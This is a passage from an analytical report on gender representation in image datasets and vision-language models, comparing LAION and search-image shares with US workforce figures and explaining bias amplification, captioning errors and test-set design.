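Later systems made fewer such errors on COCO but introduced new ones. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) used three methods to write more detailed captions for COCO's training images. ShareGPT4V relies on GPT-4 Vision, while FuseCap and CapsFusion use ChatGPT to merge the output of other vision models with the original captions.

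| Captions | Average length in tokens | Wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 2.5% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 3.2% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.4% |

The detailed captions also add people who aren't there. FuseCap's caption for a photograph of a woman eating dinner includes a smiling man nearby, and CapsFusion's caption for one of a boy putting food in his mouth includes a little girl eating a sandwich. A counting rule that discards captions with words for both genders would drop both images, although each human caption was clear about gender.

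Other captions specify a gender where the human-written caption was neutral. One COCO writer described "a snowboarder in shorts and a t-shirt", and ShareGPT4V described the same person as a young man on a skateboard. Hirota and colleagues class this as a gender misclassification. Even when such a caption gets the gender right, it changes the marking rate.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions contain more gender bias. Their main evidence is a score called LIC, which compares how accurately classifiers can tell gender from generated captions and from human ones. The score rises almost linearly with the proportion of objects that captions mention (R² = 0.99). But that fit uses only four sets of captions, and the systems that wrote them differ in other ways besides how much detail they include. The invented people are stronger evidence that rewriting captions can make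 a count less accurate.

Detailed captions are now common in training data. In a sample of about 350 million captions, *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* reports an average length of 49 for the machine-written captions and 10 for the originals. Longer captions give a model more chances to mention gender, but we can't tell from length alone whether it does so equally often for women and men.

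The usual error rates also don't show whether captions mention gender more often for one gender than the other. Xiang and colleagues count a caption as wrong if it has words for both genders, but not if it is neutral, and they record separately whether a caption reveals gender. This is sensible for judging mistakes, but a model that called every woman "a woman" and every man "a mechanic" would have an error rate of zero, while counting its captions would give a women's share of 100%.

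*BioPro* (2025) measures the use of gender words separately for clear and unclear pictures. It uses a version of COCO with 10,780 images that have a gender label and 3,410 that people marked "unsure". The paper's combined score penalises a model for using gender words on the unclear images, and for using them more or less often than the original model on the clear ones:

CBR = √(BRₙ² + (BRₑ − BRₑ of the original model)²)

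BRₙ is the percentage of captions with gender words for unclear images, and BRₑ is the percentage for clear ones. A low score therefore means fewer guesses without much loss of information. But BRₑ combines women and men, so in a set with equal numbers of each, a model that uses gender words for 95% of women and 75% of men has the same BRₑ as one that uses them for 85% of both. Reporting *w* and *m* separately would show the difference.

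The unclear images need particular attention because models may also have a default gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports the effect in its title. To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of words, the researchers repeated their analysis with different word lists, including one limited to family roles, similar nouns and pronouns, and another limited to first names. Repeating caption counts with different word lists would be useful too.

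Newer models increasingly describe appearance without naming a gender, according to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026). This lowers the marking rate in a word-list count and leaves fewer usable images. The researchers collected 14,706 ratings of 316 physical descriptions from 304 people in the United States, and found systematic associations between physical attributes and gender. A caption with no gender word can therefore still suggest a gender to a reader, and perhaps to a model trained on it.

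Anyone with Girrbach and colleagues' machine descriptions and gender labels could compare the descriptions with alt text for the same people. For images of one person, they could calculate *w* and *m* for each occupation, once from the alt text and once from the descriptions.

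## Do the image counts match who does these jobs?

For some occupations, the share of women in images closely matches their share of the workforce, but for others it is far too high or too low. Women are 37% of bartenders in LAION's images but 57% in the US workforce, and 30% of pilots in the images but 7% in the workforce.

### Ten occupations beside the workforce

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes women's share of each occupation every year, using a household survey called the Current Population Survey. The latest figures, for 2025, average only 11 months because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October. BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

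The table sets those figures beside the shares that Seshadri and colleagues found in LAION.

| Occupation in LAION | Closest BLS category | Images | Workforce | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 30.4% | 7.0% | +23.4 |
| Dentist | Dentists | 58.6% | 38.6% | +20.0 |
| Mechanic | Automotive service technicians and mechanics | 17.6% | 1.8% | +15.8 |
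| Architect | Architects, except landscape and naval | 31.4% | 29.8% | +1.6 |
| Nurse | Registered nurses | 88.8% | 87.3% | +1.5 |
| Graphic designer | Graphic designers | 52.8% | 54.2% | −1.4 |
| CEO | Chief executives | 15.0% | 33.0% | −18.0 |
| Bartender | Bartenders | 36.8% | 57.2% | −20.4 |
| Accountant | Accountants and auditors | 29.8% | 59.1% | −29.3 |
| Writer | Writers and authors | 30.2% | 66.8% | −36.6 |

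These ten illustrate all three outcomes, so they don't show how common each one is. About 30 of the 62 LAION occupations have a reasonably close BLS category. Women's share in the images is within five points of their share in the workforce for 12 of the 30, more than five points lower for 13, and more than five points higher for 5. Women's share averages 46% in the images and 51% in the workforce, and the correlation between the two shares is about 0.85. Images are therefore a fair guide to which jobs employ more women, but a poor guide to the share in any one job, where the typical error is about 12 points.

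LAION images make the most male-dominated jobs look less male than they are, so they don't simply exaggerate stereotypes. Women are under 30% of the workforce in seven of the 30 occupations, and their share of the images is higher than their share of the workforce in all seven, though only slightly for architects, chefs, surgeons and programmers. Women are underrepresented mainly in images of jobs with a more even mix. They make up 30% to 75% of workers in 17 occupations, and images show too few of them in 14 of those. Most accountants, bakers, bartenders, professors and writers are women, but most of those shown in the images are men.

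Labelling errors can't explain the 17.6% figure for mechanics. If the classifier mislabelled 2% of each gender, a true share of 1.8% would appear as only about 4%.

### Image search results

The evidence for exaggeration is somewhat stronger in image search. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three crowd workers labelled each image, and the team kept the 45 occupations whose images gave usable labels.

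They compared two models of the relationship between the women's share in the workforce, *x*, and in the images, *p*:

with exaggeration: log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·(x − 0.5)

without exaggeration: log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·log(x ÷ (1 − x))

The first model is an S-shaped curve, which pushes jobs with a gender imbalance further towards 0% or 100%. It fitted better, but the test fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06), so the evidence is suggestive at most.

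The evidence that images underrepresent women overall is firmer. The fitted value of *a* is −0.26, which means that for a job that is half women, about 43.5% of the people in the images would be women (95% interval 38.9% to 48.2%). Kay and colleagues round this to about 45%. Exaggeration and underrepresentation both reduce the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancel out in female-dominated jobs, where the share of women in the images is close to their share of the workforce.

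The team also had people rate the pictures. Raters judged images of the majority gender in an occupation to be more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate, though the researchers acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect the raters' own stereotypes. Many pictures of women construction workers were sexualised caricatures of people who almost certainly did not do the job, but a count would still include them as women construction workers.

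To test whether skewed search results affect beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. The estimates were quite accurate, explaining about 72% of the variation in the BLS figures. Two weeks later, the same people saw a page of eight search results with a manipulated gender mix and immediately gave a new estimate. On average, the page accounted for about 7% of the new estimate, and the person's earlier view accounted for most of the rest. If that weight applies evenly, replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise the estimate by about seven percentage points.

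That is a small effect for a single page, and the study didn't test whether it lasts or builds up. The researchers suggest it might, citing cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media portrayals shapes people's beliefs about the world.

### Thousands of social categories

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, worked on a much larger scale. In August 2020, they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". They searched from New York, using new accounts with no search history. Three crowd workers classified each face.

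The study gives each category a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). A score *g* converts to a women's share like this:

women's share = (1 − g) ÷ 2

Across the 685 occupations that the team could match to 2019 BLS data, women's average share was 46% in the workforce (a score of 0.08) and 42.5% in the images (a score of 0.15). The 3.5-point gap is statistically clear but modest, although in the abstract the team calls the underrepresentation of women "substantially worse" in images than in census data. An average can also hide large errors in opposite directions, as it does for pilots and accountants in LAION.

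The average shortfall of women is similar in all three comparisons, at 3.5 points here, 5 in LAION and 6.5 in Kay and colleagues' estimate for an evenly split job. But for the most male-dominated jobs, Kay and colleagues' curve predicts too few women, while LAION has too many. This may be because Google ranks its results, while Seshadri and colleagues sampled LAION captions at random. In Stanford University's *Online images speak louder than words when it comes to gender stereotypes* (2024), Guilbeault explains that search engines adapt to what people upload, download and click. Kay and colleagues' participants preferred pictures that fitted an occupation's stereotype, so clicks from search users with the same preference could push such pictures up the rankings. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference from LAION.

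Guilbeault and colleagues' main claim is that images are more gendered than text. Across the 2,986 categories they could compare, the average score was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for Google News text. The text score measures how closely a category's word is associated with words such as "she" and "he", rescaled so that the most extreme categories score −1 and 1. It isn't a share of people, so the comparison depends partly on the rescaling, although the result held under other methods.

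Their experiment avoids this problem. Of 450 people recruited to represent the US population, 423 completed the task of googling 22 occupations each. One group looked for pictures and another for written descriptions, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. For "model", the average was −0.62 after searching for pictures and −0.32 after searching for text.

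Because participants were randomly assigned, the picture search probably caused the difference. But participants rated which gender comes to mind for a job rather than estimating who does it, so the result doesn't show that they became worse informed about the workforce. On a reaction-time test of implicit bias, the picture group also showed more bias than the control group, but its difference from the text group could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers call the implicit results suggestive.

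In a follow-up, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age as well as gender in 1.4 million online images and videos and in nine language models. According to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, with the largest difference in high-status occupations. Images can therefore show the right share of women and still misrepresent their ages.

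### Why a comparison can mislead

BLS counts each employed person once, but an image count includes a person every time their picture appears, so a thousand portraits of one male president add a thousand men. Seshadri and colleagues selected the "president" captions most similar to a plain request for a photo of a president, and most of the pictures with those captions showed world leaders, often from the United States.

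The images and the workforce figures can also cover different places and times. LAION's captions are in English, but the people in the pictures can live anywhere, and the pictures can be decades old. For example, a portrait of a Victorian novelist counts towards "writer" even though the novelist isn't part of the 2025 workforce. This may help explain why LAION shows so few women writers, though nobody has checked the pictures' dates. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their searches from five other cities, including Bangalore and Singapore, and got the same overall result, so their findings probably don't depend on searching from New York. However, the workforce figures they used were still American.

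Many pictures are also staged. Guilbeault and colleagues' images came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites. Stock photographers hire models, whose gender reflects what customers buy. Kay and colleagues mention an initiative by Getty Images and LeanIn.Org to make stock pictures of working women more diverse. Efforts like this could raise women's share in images even if the workforce stayed the same.

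The job word can also correspond to several BLS categories with very different shares.

| Word | Women's share in LAION | Possible BLS categories |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 63% | Preschool and kindergarten, 97%; elementary and middle school, 79%; secondary school, 57% |
| Painter | 53% | Artists, 60%; painters and paperhangers, 11% |
| Hairdresser | 79% | Hairdressers and cosmetologists, 92%; barbers, 18% |
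| Manager | 13% | Human resources, 80%; all management occupations, 42%; construction, 9% |

The share of women among teachers in LAION is lower than in elementary schools and higher than in secondary schools. For painters, LAION's share of women would match the workforce if about 85% of the pictures showed artists and the rest showed people painting houses. FACET's much lower share of 30% would match if about 39% of its pictures showed artists. Both datasets could be accurate, or neither, and the only way to find out is to check which kind of painter the pictures show.

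Some pictures don't show the worker. Kay and colleagues dropped "hairdresser" because so many images included the client, and "baker" because it is also a surname. They also dropped "firefighter" because many of the pictures were dark silhouettes and labellers agreed on gender for only 64% of them. LAION's shares for these three jobs therefore need extra caution. The count for dentists may have a similar problem, because a picture captioned "woman at the dentist" could show only the patient.

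### What generated pictures may add

AI-generated pictures published online can end up in later web datasets. In the Midjourney audit from *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, men appeared in 73.9% of the images when the prompts didn't specify gender. Women's share is 25% if two images with unclear gender are excluded. Women are 47.1% of employed people in the United States, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the audit gave every occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people do it.

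When the prompt named the job, as in "portrait of a doctor", Midjourney drew women for only 11 of the 67 occupations. The BLS publishes the share of women for eight of those 11, and seven are mostly women, including nurses, dental hygienists and hairdressers. The exception was newscaster, whose closest BLS category is 41% women. Errors in the other direction affect the overall count more. Midjourney drew authors and bakers as men, although women are the majority of both in the US workforce.

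Describing the role without naming it changed the gender of the person shown for 15 occupations. Thirteen changed from a man to a woman, including architect, firefighter and baker. Florist and interior designer changed from a woman to a man, even though 83% of interior designers are women. With one image per job and prompt style, some changes would happen by chance, but a split of 13 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.007).

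Suppose a dataset's photographs have a women's share of 45%, and generated pictures with a share of 25% are added until they make up a fifth of the total. The combined share would be 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 25%, or 41%. The real effect depends on what people ask for and which results they publish.

### Which share should images aim for?

Workforce shares are a natural target for anyone who wants pictures to inform people accurately. Matching them would correct the shortage of women in pictures of accountants and bartenders, but only about one in 55 pictures of mechanics would show a woman. A collection that matches the workforce also repeats its current imbalance.

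Supporters of equal numbers care more about how pictures might affect people's expectations. If repeated exposure shapes which careers people consider, an even mix could widen their choices. An even mix is less accurate, but Kay and colleagues' experiment suggests that a single page would mislead people only slightly. For example, someone who correctly believes that 2% of car mechanics are women might raise that estimate to roughly 5% after seeing an evenly split page. Such a small effect also gives less reason to expect one balanced page to change anyone's career plans.

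Search companies have a commercial reason to leave the results alone, because Kay and colleagues' participants gave higher quality ratings to pages with more men for male-dominated jobs and more women for female-dominated ones. The researchers list three options: accepting exaggerated results, matching the workforce, or balancing the genders. They decline to recommend any of them. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO* (2015), Munson says that designers may reach different conclusions but should make "conscious choices".

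For 18 of the 30 occupations compared earlier, women's share in LAION would have to move in the same direction to match either the workforce or an even split. It would rise for CEOs and writers, for example, and fall for dentists. The two targets conflict for the other 12, including pilots, mechanics and librarians. Women make up 30% of pilots in LAION, which is above their share of the workforce but below half.

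The best way to handle those conflicts is to base the target on how the images will be used. An encyclopedia article about the state of the aviation industry has good reason to show mostly men as pilots, while a careers website for schoolchildren has good reason to show both genders equally. Seshadri and colleagues make a similar point about judging models, which is that comparing the output with the training data answers a different question from comparing it with the real workforce. However, anyone can pick a use afterwards to justify the images they already have, so developers should state the use and the target before they count.

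Whatever the target, someone has to check how the pictures portray people as well as how many women and men they show. A developer could reach an even split for construction workers by adding the sexualised pictures of women that Kay and colleagues found, but then a smaller share of the pictures of women would show them believably at work.

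## What does a model learn from lopsided counts?

A model trained on images with lopsided gender counts learns the base rate and relies on it most when a picture is hard to read. If the model must give one answer per picture, its output can be more lopsided than the data, an effect called bias amplification.

Suppose a dataset has three images of men repairing bicycles for every image of a woman doing so. A new picture shows someone bent over a wheel, with a hairstyle that is twice as common among the women in such pictures as among the men. To combine the two, multiply the odds:

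odds of man to woman = 3/1 × 1/2 = 3/2

The visible evidence favours "woman" 2:1, but the odds are still 3:2 for "man", a probability of 60%. A model that must choose will answer "man" for 100% of pictures like this one, even though the probability for each is only 60%.

For example, a dataset might have 60 unclear images, 45 of men and 15 of women. If a third of the men and two-thirds of the women have a particular hairstyle, that makes 15 men and 10 women with it, and 30 men and 5 women without it. "Man" is the better guess in both groups, so the model labels all 60 as men. If the dataset also has 40 clear images with the same gender mix, and the model labels those correctly, women's share falls from 25% in the data to 10% in the output.

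Always choosing the more likely answer also gives the best score. For the 25 people with the hairstyle, "man" is right 60% of the time. Guessing "man" for a random 60% of them and "woman" for the rest would better match the split in the data but would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Unclear pictures are common enough for this to matter. They make up 24% of the COCO images that *BioPro* uses.

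### How much amplification to expect

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived the size of the effect for a classifier that always makes the best possible guess. They assume that the visible clues follow normal distributions (bell curves) and measure the distance *D* between the two groups in standard deviations. If men's share of the data is *p*, then:

men's share of the answers = 1 − (1 − p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2)

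β = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For data with three men to every woman, the formula gives these results:

| Distance between women and men, *D* | Women's share of the answers (25% in the data) | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 21% | 67% |
| 3 | 24% | 87% |

When the clues separate women and men well, the share of women in the output nearly matches the data, but when the clues barely separate them, the output includes almost no women. With equal numbers of women and men, this kind of amplification is zero however well the clues separate them. Leino and colleagues also show that removing it makes the classifier less accurate, as long as the new pictures have the same imbalance as the training pictures.

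Another kind of amplification is avoidable. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard training method, gives too much weight to weak clues when training data is scarce. If more of these clues point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often, even when the classes are the same size. Adding data or removing the overweighted clues reduces this effect, and removing the clues doesn't lower accuracy.

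A model can also use gender as a clue to the activity. In controlled experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found amplification mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict. A model that can recognise a woman but not what she is holding might therefore use her gender to guess "cooking". Amplification also varied with the model's accuracy, size and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data.

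Later theoretical work examines the training process. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) models how design choices, such as the number of parameters, interact with group imbalance and mislabelled data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that standard training can produce nearly the same model as learning the majority's traits alone. They also calculate a minimum for the extra training needed to learn the traits specific to the minority.

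### The first measurements

Zhao and colleagues first measured the effect in 2017. They trained one model to predict the verb and the roles in imSitu images and another to predict the objects and the person's gender in COCO images. They then ran both on new images and compared the gender shares in the predictions with those in the training data:

mean amplification = average over concepts of (majority gender's share in predictions − its share in training)

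The majority gender is the one with more than half of the concept's training images. Mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu, or five percentage points, and 0.036 for COCO. (The results table gives 0.032 for COCO, with no explanation for the difference.) On a second set of new images, the figures were 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO.

| Verb in imSitu | Men's share in training | Men's share in predictions |
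|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| Tuning | 87.8% | 100% |

More lopsided concepts tended to show more amplification. Where one gender had a training share above 0.7, mean amplification was 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects. "Serving" is an exception, since it started fairly close to even but moved by 28 points.

Only 45.75% of the verbs showed amplification, compared with 65.67% of the objects. For most verbs, the predictions were no more lopsided than the training data, but the mean is still positive because the increases were larger than the decreases.

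These models were also weak by today's standards. The imSitu model got the verb and a role right only about 24% of the time, so its guesses often had little basis except the base rate. Its mistakes about verbs also affected the gender shares, since labelling a woman washing dishes as "cooking" would add a woman to the cooks. The fall in men's share of cooking from 33% to 16% therefore doesn't mean that the model mistook half the male cooks for women.

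At least some of this amplification was avoidable. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the imSitu model's predictions to bring each verb's gender ratio within five points of its training ratio, as far as possible. Mean amplification on the second set of images fell from 0.042 to 0.025, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%.

Amplification is harder to measure in written captions, because captions can express gender in many ways. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) point out in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* that the LIC score can detect amplification but not its source. They propose a directional score that separates the effect of gender on the rest of the caption from the effect of the rest of the caption on gender.

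### The amplification paradox

Image generators can vary their output instead of always producing the likeliest answer. A generator that has learned a 60% probability of "man" can draw men in 60% of its pictures, so there is no obvious cause for it to amplify the imbalance. Stable Diffusion still seemed to amplify it, and Seshadri and colleagues set out to explain why.

They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 four short prompts for each of their 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]", and generated 500 images per prompt. For each occupation, they calculated:

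amplification = |women's % in generated images − 50| − |women's % in training images − 50|

They then changed which training captions they compared with the output and, finally, the prompts themselves.

| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Mean amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender information | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
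| Only those most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar to the prompts, without gender information | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Only those without gender information | The same captions | 2.05 |
| Any that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |

In the opening example from Seshadri and colleagues, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those the model draws. The short prompts contain no gender word, and training captions for engineers leave gender out more often when the engineer is a man. Women are also 10% of the training engineers whose captions leave gender out, so for this occupation the model reproduces the proportion of women in the images with those captions.

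The wording of the prompt also changes the result, so a single prompt is a poor basis for any claim about a generator. After both adjustments to the captions, amplification was only 1.11 points with the "photo of the face" prompt but still 8.72 with "A portrait photo of". Requests for a portrait of an attorney gave mostly men, while requests for an attorney at work gave mostly women.

This work refutes the idea that Stable Diffusion made occupations 12.57 points more lopsided than comparable training examples, but it doesn't show that amplification is absent. Even the 0.68 and 2.05 points are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the averages exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output. The 0.68 is also a lower bound, as Seshadri and colleagues say, because most of the captions used for it state the gender and the model had already seen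 them in training.

The result doesn't undermine the 2017 measurements either, which came from models that had to choose one answer. It also doesn't change what users get from the generator. A short request for an engineer still produces a woman 10% of the time, although women are 25% of the engineers in the dataset.

Studies of newer generators mostly compare their images with the workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that four versions of Stable Diffusion underrepresented women relative to the US workforce by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points. The gap was smallest for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but SDXL had a larger gap than the two older versions. Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce figures but 1% to 18% in the generated images.

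*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that image generators exaggerated men's majority in stereotypically male professions but roughly matched the workforce in stereotypically female ones. But *Newer Is Not Fairer* found women underrepresented by 26 to 46 points in occupations it classes as female. The two papers tested different models and lists of jobs, which may explain the disagreement. Neither comparison can show bias amplification in the sense used here, because the shortage of women could already be in the training data.

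### From LAION-400M's counts to two kinds of model

Girrbach and colleagues made the most direct comparison between counts and models. Seshadri and colleagues had compared 62 occupations, but the labels for LAION-400M let Girrbach's team compare thousands of concepts. For each concept, they compared women's share in the data with a measure of gender bias in the model.

For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, they measured how closely the model associates a word with pictures of women and with pictures of men:

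bias = (mean similarity to women's images − mean similarity to men's images) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

Researchers prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word, aimed for 100 usable pictures that each showed one person, and calculated the share that showed women. The models' developers trained them on parts of LAION-5B, so this comparison assumes that the two datasets have similar gender shares.

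They then fitted a straight line through the concepts. R² is the fraction of the variation between concepts that the line accounts for.

| Model | R² across 2,261 social categories |
|---|---|
| CLIP, depending on the pictures used to test it | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.63 |

The CLIP result was highest when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and the pattern held for 12 CLIP models. R² was lower for the other list, which has 356 words. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this is because that list has more general words, such as adjectives, which often appear in captions of pictures without people. Fitting curved lines raised R² by only one to three points.

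The abstract describes this as predicting "60-70% of gender bias", which is easy to misread. R² measures how closely the concepts fit a straight line, not how lopsided the output is. Suppose three concepts have women's shares of 20%, 50% and 80% in the data, and 5%, 35% and 65% in the output. R² would be 1, although the model drew too few women for all three. The result is therefore consistent with a model that amplifies the imbalance in its data, reproduces it or reduces it.

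R² doesn't prove that the counts caused the bias either. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* reports a correlation of 0.87 between men's share of a profession in US labour data and in generated images, which corresponds to an R² of 0.76. The generators did not learn from labour statistics, but both sets of figures reflect the same society. LAION's counts could predict a model's bias partly because they reflect that society too.

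Stable Diffusion could also have picked up some of its bias from its text encoder, which comes from OpenAI's CLIP and was trained on data that is not public. For the CLIP models, a model's bias could even have shaped the data, since LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to choose which image-text pairs to keep. If that model matched "nurse" better with pictures of women, the filter would have raised the share of women among pictures of nurses.

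To establish cause, researchers have to change the counts and retrain the model. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 150 CLIP models, each trained on a billion image-text pairs from the WebLI dataset. They trained some on the original data and others on a version in which gender and occupation were uncorrelated. The models trained on the balanced data had weaker associations between gender and occupation.

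They also switched some models from one version of the data to the other during training. The associations grew weaker the longer a model spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. This is hard to explain unless the counts are one of the causes.

Balancing did not remove the associations completely, and indirect links may be one reason. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if the data has equal numbers of female and male pilots, a cockpit looks like other machines, and pictures of machines may show mostly men, so a model could still link pilots with men. Girrbach and colleagues' straight line leaves out such links because it uses only each concept's own share of women.

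### People whose gender isn't visible

Modern vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, rarely get a person's gender wrong when it is clear in the image. Xiang and colleagues tested six models on COCO images of one person and found that each model's error rates for women and men differed by less than two percentage points.

The differences were much larger when the models had to complete phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient" for pictures of two people. MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 points higher when the correct pronoun was "her", while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher when it was "his". A small gap on clear pictures is therefore weak evidence of a small gap in harder cases, and the errors don't always favour men.

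*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tests models on images of people whose gender is unclear. The researchers used Google's Gemini to generate images of faceless or hidden workers in 15 occupations, about 60 for each, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender. They showed the images to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

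When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually said the person was a man. When asked whether the person was male or female, all four mostly answered "male".

| Occupation | Women's share of the US workforce | "Female" answers, range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7% | 12% to 42% |
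| Scientist | 49% | 2% to 12% |
| Florist | 66% | 12% to 18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42% to 67% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3% to 12% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 27% to 60% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 60% to 88% |

The base rate for each job can't explain this pattern by itself. Hairdressers are 79% women in LAION, so a model with no other evidence should answer "female", though they are only 20% women in FACET, and these models learned from other data. All four models answered "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, which suggests something in the pictures influenced them. The generated figures may have had builds or clothes that the models associate with men, even though the person checking the images saw no sign of gender.

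The researchers compared the models' internal representations of each image with lists of male and female words, and found that the models had learned some of the female associations. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representations were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this faded or reversed before the output, while male associations lasted to the output.

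These associations appear to affect the model's answers. When researchers removed the difference between female and male words from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and stayed at 0% for firefighters. The drop for nurses is large, but the test used only 20 images per occupation.

The pattern doesn't seem to come from safety training, because a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed a milder form of it. The language part of the model isn't an obvious source either, since the female association grew stronger towards the output when the researchers supplied the name of a female-dominated job without a picture.

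The researchers doubt that a simple majority of men in the training data explains the male default, because it also appears for jobs that are not mostly male. Caption writers sometimes call a blurred or hidden figure "a man" without being able to tell, so models may learn that hidden figures are usually men, which might explain more of the default. If being hidden favoured "man" by 10:1, that would outweigh odds of about 4:1 for women among hairdressers. Testing this would require counting how captions describe hidden figures in each occupation.

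Models also pick up lopsided counts from the prompt, without further training. Xiang and colleagues showed MiniCPM-o 2.6 eight example pictures, all of women, before asking it to choose pronouns for pictures that each showed one person. Its error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men without the examples, but 27.2 points higher for men with them.

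## What goes wrong in testing, and do equal counts fix it?

A test set with far more images of one gender can hide a model's failures on the other. If an occupation or activity has very few images of one gender, the model's accuracy on that group is almost unknown. Equal counts solve the first problem, but they help with the second only if there are many images of each gender. Even then, a model may get some answers right by guessing gender from the background.

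PAO-EvalBias, collected in 2023, has 40 images of women mechanics and 620 of men. A program that always answers "man" is right for 620 of the 660 images, or 94%, but wrong for every woman. A model that recognises 90% of the women and 90% of the men scores 90%, so a ranking by overall accuracy would put the program first. Averaging the separate accuracies for women and men gives 50% for the program and 90% for the model.

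Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating accuracy separately for each gender, but the separate figures are of little use when an occupation has very few images of one gender. If a model gets five of the six women porters right, its accuracy is 83%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 97%. One more right answer would raise its accuracy by 17 points. For the 188 men porters, the same accuracy has an interval of about 78% to 88%.

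The smaller cell also limits how well a test can measure the gap between women and men. If *a* is accuracy and *n* is the number of images, the approximate 95% margin of error on the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a(women)·(1 − a(women)) ÷ n(women) + a(men)·(1 − a(men)) ÷ n(men))

For a model that is right 80% of the time for both genders, different sets of mechanics would give these margins:

| Women | Men | Margin on the gap, in points |
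|---|---|---|
| 40 | 620 | ±13 |
| 40 | 40 | ±18 |
| 240 | 620 | ±6 |
| 330 | 330 | ±6 |

Deleting 580 pictures of men would make the counts equal but make the test worse. Adding 200 pictures of women would halve the margin of error, although the counts would still be far from equal.

### Tests that resemble the training data

Developers often split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so both have the same imbalances. Suppose men are 90% of the surfers in each. A captioning model that writes "man" whenever a picture contains a surfboard would get the gender right for 90% of the surfers in the test set, without using anything about the person. If the test set had equal numbers of female and male surfers, the model would be right for 50%.

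Burns and colleagues measured the effect in 2018 with a captioning model trained on COCO. They tested it on images with COCO's usual gender mix and on a random sample of 500 images of women and 500 of men. The model gave the wrong gender in 12.8% of captions on the usual mix and 19.3% on the balanced sample.

The model was the same in both tests. On the first set, it misgendered 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. Those rates average 12.8% when women are 29% of the images and 19.2% when they are half. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from giving women more weight. Reporting the two error rates separately would already have revealed the problem.

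The team also mapped which parts of each image most influenced the model's choice of gender word. The most influential point fell on the person in only 37% of images, compared with 21% for a point chosen at random. Such maps are a crude guide to how a model works, but the captions also suggest that it relied on context. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by people used a male word, compared with 81% of those written by the model.

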